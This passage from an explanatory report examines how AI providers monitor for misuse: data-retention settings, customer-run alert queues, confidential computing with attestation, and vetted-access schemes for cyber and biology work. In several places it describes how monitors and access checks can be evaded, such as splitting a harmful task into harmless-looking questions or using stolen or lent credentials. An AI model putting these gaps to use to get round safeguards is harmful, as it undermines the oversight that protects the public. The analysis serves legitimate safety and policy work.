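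Even an approved customer can lose the arrangement for particular models. OpenAI reserves the right to move the customer to one of two other settings, with written notice in advance:

- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing:** OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Nobody at the company reviews the content unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention:** OpenAI may keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. It can impose this setting only if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

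Safety Retention gives investigators the evidence that the narrow signal lacks, but only from the day it begins. Earlier conversations stay with the customer. Customers are notified in advance, which is fair to honest businesses because they can move sensitive work elsewhere, but the notice also warns dishonest ones.

A separate exception covers images that may show child sexual abuse. US law requires providers to report apparent cases, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review regardless of the customer's chosen setting. OpenAI also stores some data briefly for technical reasons. For example, the system may keep encrypted results of its computations on a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work.

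Retention is sometimes legal in regulated fields. US health privacy law allows a hospital to give patient records to a supplier under a special contract, and OpenAI lets customers with such a contract process patient data under either of the settings above. These customers object to retention more because of trust, contracts and cost than because of a legal ban.

### When the customer is the problem

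Letting the customer investigate works well when an employee misuses a model or a thief steals the company's access key. The employer has good reason to stop the misuse and knows better than an AI company what its staff should be doing. If a toxicologist at a drug company triggers an alert, a colleague can probably resolve it in minutes.

This approach fails when the customer is the wrongdoer. Anthropic found a platform serving life scientists in unsupported countries. Its operator would have been very unlikely to report its own service, and an alert would only have told the operator that the monitor had noticed something. Resellers are a less extreme case, since they may be honest but reluctant to investigate people who pay them.

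OpenAI's design deals with this better because the company receives its own signal and can act without the customer's help. But it has to act on very little evidence, and many alerts will be false if misuse is rare. OpenAI could ask for an explanation before suspending anyone, and customers who want to appeal can choose to share the relevant conversations. A wrongdoer can refuse to share them, or share only the harmless ones. A law firm may also have to refuse because the conversations belong to its clients, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt.

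Honest customers also take on work that the provider used to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers at regulated firms that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. If a company runs 100,000 sessions a month and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it gets 100 false alarms, which take 50 hours to review at half an hour each. A large bank can handle this, but a small firm may start to close alerts without reading them.

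The provider also learns less from its mistakes. Anthropic analysed flagged conversations and discovered that its classifiers were flagging Dungeons & Dragons statistics. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it does not use the stored conversations to train its models or classifiers. Customer complaints can reveal false alarms, but not misuse that the monitor missed.

Storing each customer's data separately may also hide patterns that span several customers. Both companies say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the monitor can compare conversations from different organisations. If it cannot, someone who works through several organisations will look like several unrelated users.

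Neither system can find a pattern in a single short question with an ordinary answer. With ordinary retention, the provider could still search its records if a tip arrived within 30 days, but with customer storage, only the customer can search them.

### Private Inference and the problem of proof

Customers have to take much of this on trust. Gogia considers the technology feasible and sees verification as the hard part. Outsiders would want to check both that the provider's staff cannot read the conversations and that the monitor catches misuse without too many false alarms.

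OpenAI is working on technical evidence for the first claim. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company began testing a feature called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. A computer normally has to decrypt data in its memory before a program can work on it, so the machine's operator could in principle read the data. Private Inference uses confidential computing, in which special hardware isolates the data so that even the operator cannot read it during processing.

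Customers can check such a system through remote attestation, which typically works like this:

1. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
4. If they match, it sends the data. Otherwise it refuses.

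The check shows which program is running, but someone still has to inspect it to know that the program does not copy conversations elsewhere. Every update changes the fingerprint and may require a new inspection. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of technology, lists software updates among the challenges, along with appeals, incidents and the question of which parts of the system people have to trust.

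*OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Private Inference as one of two parts of a package for businesses. The other is zero data retention with Private Safety Processing. Monitoring is still possible in principle with Private Inference, because a classifier or a probe could run inside the isolated hardware next to the model and send out only an alert. But Private Inference hinders methods that end with a person reading the text. Hierarchical summarization, for instance, depends on reviewers who can open the original conversations.

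The second claim needs different evidence, because a monitor that keeps conversations completely private may still be inaccurate. Neither company's announcement gives the recall or false positive rate of its new system. Independent testers could measure both on artificial conversations without reading anyone's real ones. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Error rates published by such assessors would be much better evidence than a company's own promise.

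### The case for monitoring less

Civil-liberties objections concern the storage and monitoring of conversations as well as who reads the flagged ones. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, faith and failing marriages. If the company keeps a record of these conversations, a thief can steal it, a court can demand it, and the company can later use it for another purpose. People who know they are being monitored may also avoid legitimate questions about drugs, weapons or extremism. These harms affect everyone, though monitoring is useful in very few cases.

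The new designs also give the best protection to those with the most bargaining power. Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 business customers, including the largest US banks. Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its free or paid personal plans. Anthropic also keeps its personal users' conversations. A bank can therefore keep its merger plans from the provider's staff, but someone asking about a medical diagnosis on a personal account cannot get the same arrangement.

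In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with such records. A company must collect personal data for a specific purpose, use no more than that purpose requires, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It also needs a legal basis. If that basis is its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, the company must weigh that interest against its users' rights. Ordinary conversations often contain information about health, religion or political opinions, which has extra protection.

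In its European privacy policy, OpenAI lists preventing misuse, including by monitoring content, as one of its purposes for using personal data. The GDPR sets no fixed number of days for storing data for this purpose. A company could defend storing it for 30 days if it showed that a shorter period would miss serious attacks, and figures on how many cases it found after one, seven and 30 days would help. Replacing human reviewers with software reduces the intrusion, but the legal duties remain because the GDPR also treats automated analysis as processing.

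European judges have also objected to storing everyone's data to find a few offenders. In 2014, in a case brought by Digital Rights Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. In 2020, the court accepted that a state could order such general retention for a limited time when it faced a serious threat to national security. These rulings concern laws that force companies to keep data, so they do not decide what an AI company may store for its own purposes, but they support the idea that only very serious dangers can justify very broad monitoring.

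Limiting monitoring to the gravest harms would also reduce false alarms. Suppose a monitor looks for 20 kinds of misuse and, for each, has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless account. It will wrongly flag about 2% of harmless accounts. If it looks only for biological weapons and major cyberattacks, the figure drops to about 0.2%. Anthropic's new system is also fairly narrow. It searches for serious misuse, such as the development of cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials.

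A very short list has drawbacks. Fraud has so far harmed many more people than biological attacks, and a company that could detect it but chose not to look would have to explain that choice to the victims. A short list can also grow, because once a monitor reads everything, the company only has to change its instructions to search for something else.

A monitor that looks only for plans for biological attacks still has to read every conversation, including those about diagnoses and marriages. A company could protect more people's privacy by storing only the conversations that a classifier has flagged, as OpenAI does under Safety Retention. This would work for requests that look suspicious on their own, but not for a harmful task split into parts that each look harmless, because the classifier would flag none of the parts and the company would have no stored conversations to piece together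 later.

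## Can rules about who gets access replace detection?

A provider can also find out who its customers are before answering them. Under a trusted-access scheme, it blocks its models' most sensitive abilities for the general public and opens them to people who can show they need them for legitimate work. Similarly, a pharmacist who requires a prescription for certain medicines doesn't have to judge from the wording of a request whether the customer is ill.

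An access scheme can treat two people differently even if they send exactly the same text, which no classifier of single exchanges can do. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would not achieve this either, because, as Wybitul points out, even the more robust "unlearning" methods ignore context and would take the knowledge away from toxicologists and poisoners alike. With an access scheme, a company can keep one model and change the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users.

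GovAI counts access control as one of five current safeguards against extreme misuse. The others are filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, and testing before release. The tests help developers decide who should have access, so they can tighten the rules as models become more capable.

### Redwood Research's proposal

The research organisation Redwood Research argued for an identity-checked service when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* starts from the assumption that people will keep finding ways to trick models into answering. For biology, it proposes the following:

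1. The developer leaves the riskiest biology data out of its general model's training and checks that the model is weak in the subject.
2. It trains a second version on the missing data and offers this as a separate service.
3. Users of that service prove their identity, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price. The price discourages unnecessary use and pays for the extra checks.
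4. Several AI monitors score each exchange, and human experts read the most suspicious ones.
5. The company permanently bans anyone it finds seeking help with a biological weapon and refers them to the FBI.

The identity check matters most in the last step, because a ban means little if the person can open another account the same afternoon. It also allows the monitors to be fairly poor. Suppose they catch each harmful query with a probability of only 5%, while sending 0.1% of all queries to human reviewers. The chance of catching someone at least once in *n* queries is

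1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Harmful queries needed | Chance of catching the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Redwood Research gives the figure for 100 queries and expects that a real attempt would need hundreds or thousands. It says that one to 30 very good answers might be enough, but thinks this is less likely. For short answers, the whole proposal depends on that judgement. The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance to catch the user, but someone who finds a way to mislead the monitors once may be able to do it every time.

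The number of attackers matters too. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 70%. Redwood Research proposes tracking how much serious misuse is discovered. If more than three investigations were open at once, the company running the service would have to close it or spend much more on review.

### Schemes for security professionals

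OpenAI and Anthropic now run schemes that resemble parts of this proposal, although they mostly loosen safeguards on existing models instead of withholding training data. The companies initially differed in how widely they offered access. In April 2026, about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was expanding its scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

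Anthropic has since opened its scheme more widely. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the field is dual use. Verified professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two levels.

| Level | Who can apply | Examples of the work it opens up |
|---|---|---|
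| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
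| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Before approving an applicant for looser safeguards, OpenAI considers their identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Even after approval, the looser safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them and the user turns them on for a request, so a security team can still do routine work under the ordinary rules. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only at the Red level. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval and accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

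Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in more detail the evidence applicants must provide. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent work, such as a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

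Neither company stops monitoring the people it approves. Anthropic normally requires data retention, except from organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. It prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level. OpenAI keeps some safeguards at the Red level. A customer that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing, so an automated monitor can still look for patterns across the customer's requests.

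The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic may be unable to confirm who they are, or their main business may not be cyber defence. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force them to hand over their access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

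Neither company's description of its scheme gives the number of applicants or the share refused. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, and says high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Without refusal figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks keep out many dangerous applicants, many honest ones or hardly anyone.

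### Schemes for biologists

Biology has the same dual-use problem. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for professional drug development, because it passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

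Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to fill this gap. It gives approved scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants when it announced the model. At that time, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

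OpenAI has run several access schemes. An older one, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. In April 2026, the company released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life scientists, to qualified business customers in the US. Customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved people in secure settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

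GPT-Rosalind has two levels, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as suitable for everyday tasks, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research as intended for frontier work. Discovery has stricter monitoring, although its models are less advanced. OpenAI thus relies more on monitoring for organisations it has approved for less, and more on vetting for the most sensitive work.

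Another scheme loosens the biology safeguards on OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer must also name someone to watch for threats from its own staff, and report any suspected unauthorised access or misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. This makes the customer responsible for part of the monitoring, as do the new systems that store conversations on the customer's side.

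Google has also used selective access. In April 2025, it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, free to selected organisations and professionals for research. Anthropic's scheme also covers Google's Agent Platform, where businesses using Claude must switch on data sharing with Anthropic before they can use the cyber access they have been granted.

### What an identity check adds to a single line

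Suppose 1,000 people ask the same specialised question, and one of them means harm. If a company's vetting approved 60% of the honest people and 2% of the harmful ones, about one in 30,000 of those approved would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000. The vetting cuts the odds that a user is harmful by a factor of thirty. That is about 4.9 bits of evidence, or slightly more than three independent signs of honesty that each shift the odds by a factor of three.

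Most importantly, the company has this evidence before a person's first question. A monitor that adds up weak signs may need dozens of requests, but an identity check works just as well for someone who will ask only one. But in this example, the company also turns away about 400 of the 999 honest people.

The company still has to recognise which questions require special access. Fable 5.1, for instance, is allowed to look for flaws in software, but requests to exploit those flaws go to a weaker model, so a classifier must tell the two apart. Recognising the subject of a question is usually easier than judging the asker's intent, because the subject tends to be clear from the text. But access rules don't cover questions that nobody would think to restrict, such as the boiling point of water. Restricting that answer would mean checking the identity of everyone who asks, including people who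 only want to cook. Someone who splits a task into such questions can avoid the restricted subjects altogether.

Approval is also weak evidence of what a person intends on a particular day. Many of the scientists in Anthropic's September misuse report would probably have passed a check of qualifications alone. Anthropic tries to address this by considering an institution's government ties and customers, but those facts describe the whole institution and can't be used to tell which of two colleagues in the same laboratory has a harmful purpose.

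### Stolen and lent credentials

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who used virtual machines in the US and an automatically generated account to reach Claude. Passport checks would make that harder, but they would not stop a verified scientist from sending questions for a friend, or a thief from using the scientist's account.

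The companies try to make credentials harder to steal or share. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for outsiders. Security firms need separate approval from Anthropic to use its scheme for clients. If an organisation exceeds its number of approved users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic also requires keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow such keys at all. Under the seven-day limit, the activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign on stolen keys would have had to keep stealing new ones. But seven days is long enough to ask a single question. If the thief asks something the real owner might have asked, later monitoring has little to detect. Linking accounts by the content of their requests also helps little when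 there is only one request.

### Who is left out

The schemes give more access to people with an employer. Individuals can get the lowest level of cyber access from either company, but independent researchers normally cannot apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access, however skilled they are. GPT-Rosalind is open to organisations, and its special plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities. A biologist who is between jobs, or who works at a small institute in a country that worries Anthropic's reviewers, may be unable to get a question answered even with an excellent reason for asking it.

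Many of them will not need special access. Anthropic says people can use its general models for everyday secure programming, including reviewing code and fixing known flaws. The exclusion is more serious in drug research, where the blocked questions are part of the daily work. Charging five times as much for a biology service, as Redwood Research suggested, would further disadvantage poorly funded laboratories unless someone subsidised them.

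A company could reduce the harm by accepting other evidence, such as published work or a reference from a recognised scientist. Anthropic already does something like this for security firms. Accepting more kinds of evidence would help more honest people get access, but impostors would also have more kinds of evidence they could forge.

### Openly released models

None of these rules applies to a model that anyone can download. Users can run it on their own computers without an account and change it to weaken its safeguards. Redwood Research says its proposal does not help with such models. It argues that developers should not openly release models that make biological weapons much easier to build until strong defences against those weapons exist or other steps in making them are hard enough.

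How much open models weaken access control depends on what the restricted model adds. If it can solve a problem that no open model can, vetting its users is useful for as long as that advantage lasts. A single ordinary fact is more likely to be available from an open model or a textbook, so strict rules on access to it may inconvenience honest users while barely delaying malicious ones.

### Checks by suppliers

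Some harmful plans also require a physical purchase, which gives someone outside the AI industry a chance to intervene. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measures across society to complement technical safeguards against the biological misuse of AI. One measure is screening by companies that make synthetic DNA to order. They can check whether a customer has a legitimate use for the product and whether the order matches a sequence of concern, then ask questions or refuse the sale. They can do this whether the buyer got the idea from a restricted model, an open model or a book.

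Much of this screening has been voluntary. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require checks. The US has worked through research funding. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed that deadline.

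A separate US policy under the same order, released on 28 July 2026, covers the research itself. It requires institutions with federal life-science funding to set up a five-expert review committee by January 2027, according to Granted's *Every Institution With Federal Life Sciences Funding Must Stand Up a New ...* (2026). A committee that knows a laboratory's projects has far more context than an AI company that sees one question from one of the laboratory's scientists, but the committee has no authority over people who work outside such institutions.

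Supplier checks are most useful when the missing information is useless without a hard-to-get material. They don't protect against a harmful line of code, which needs only a computer to run.
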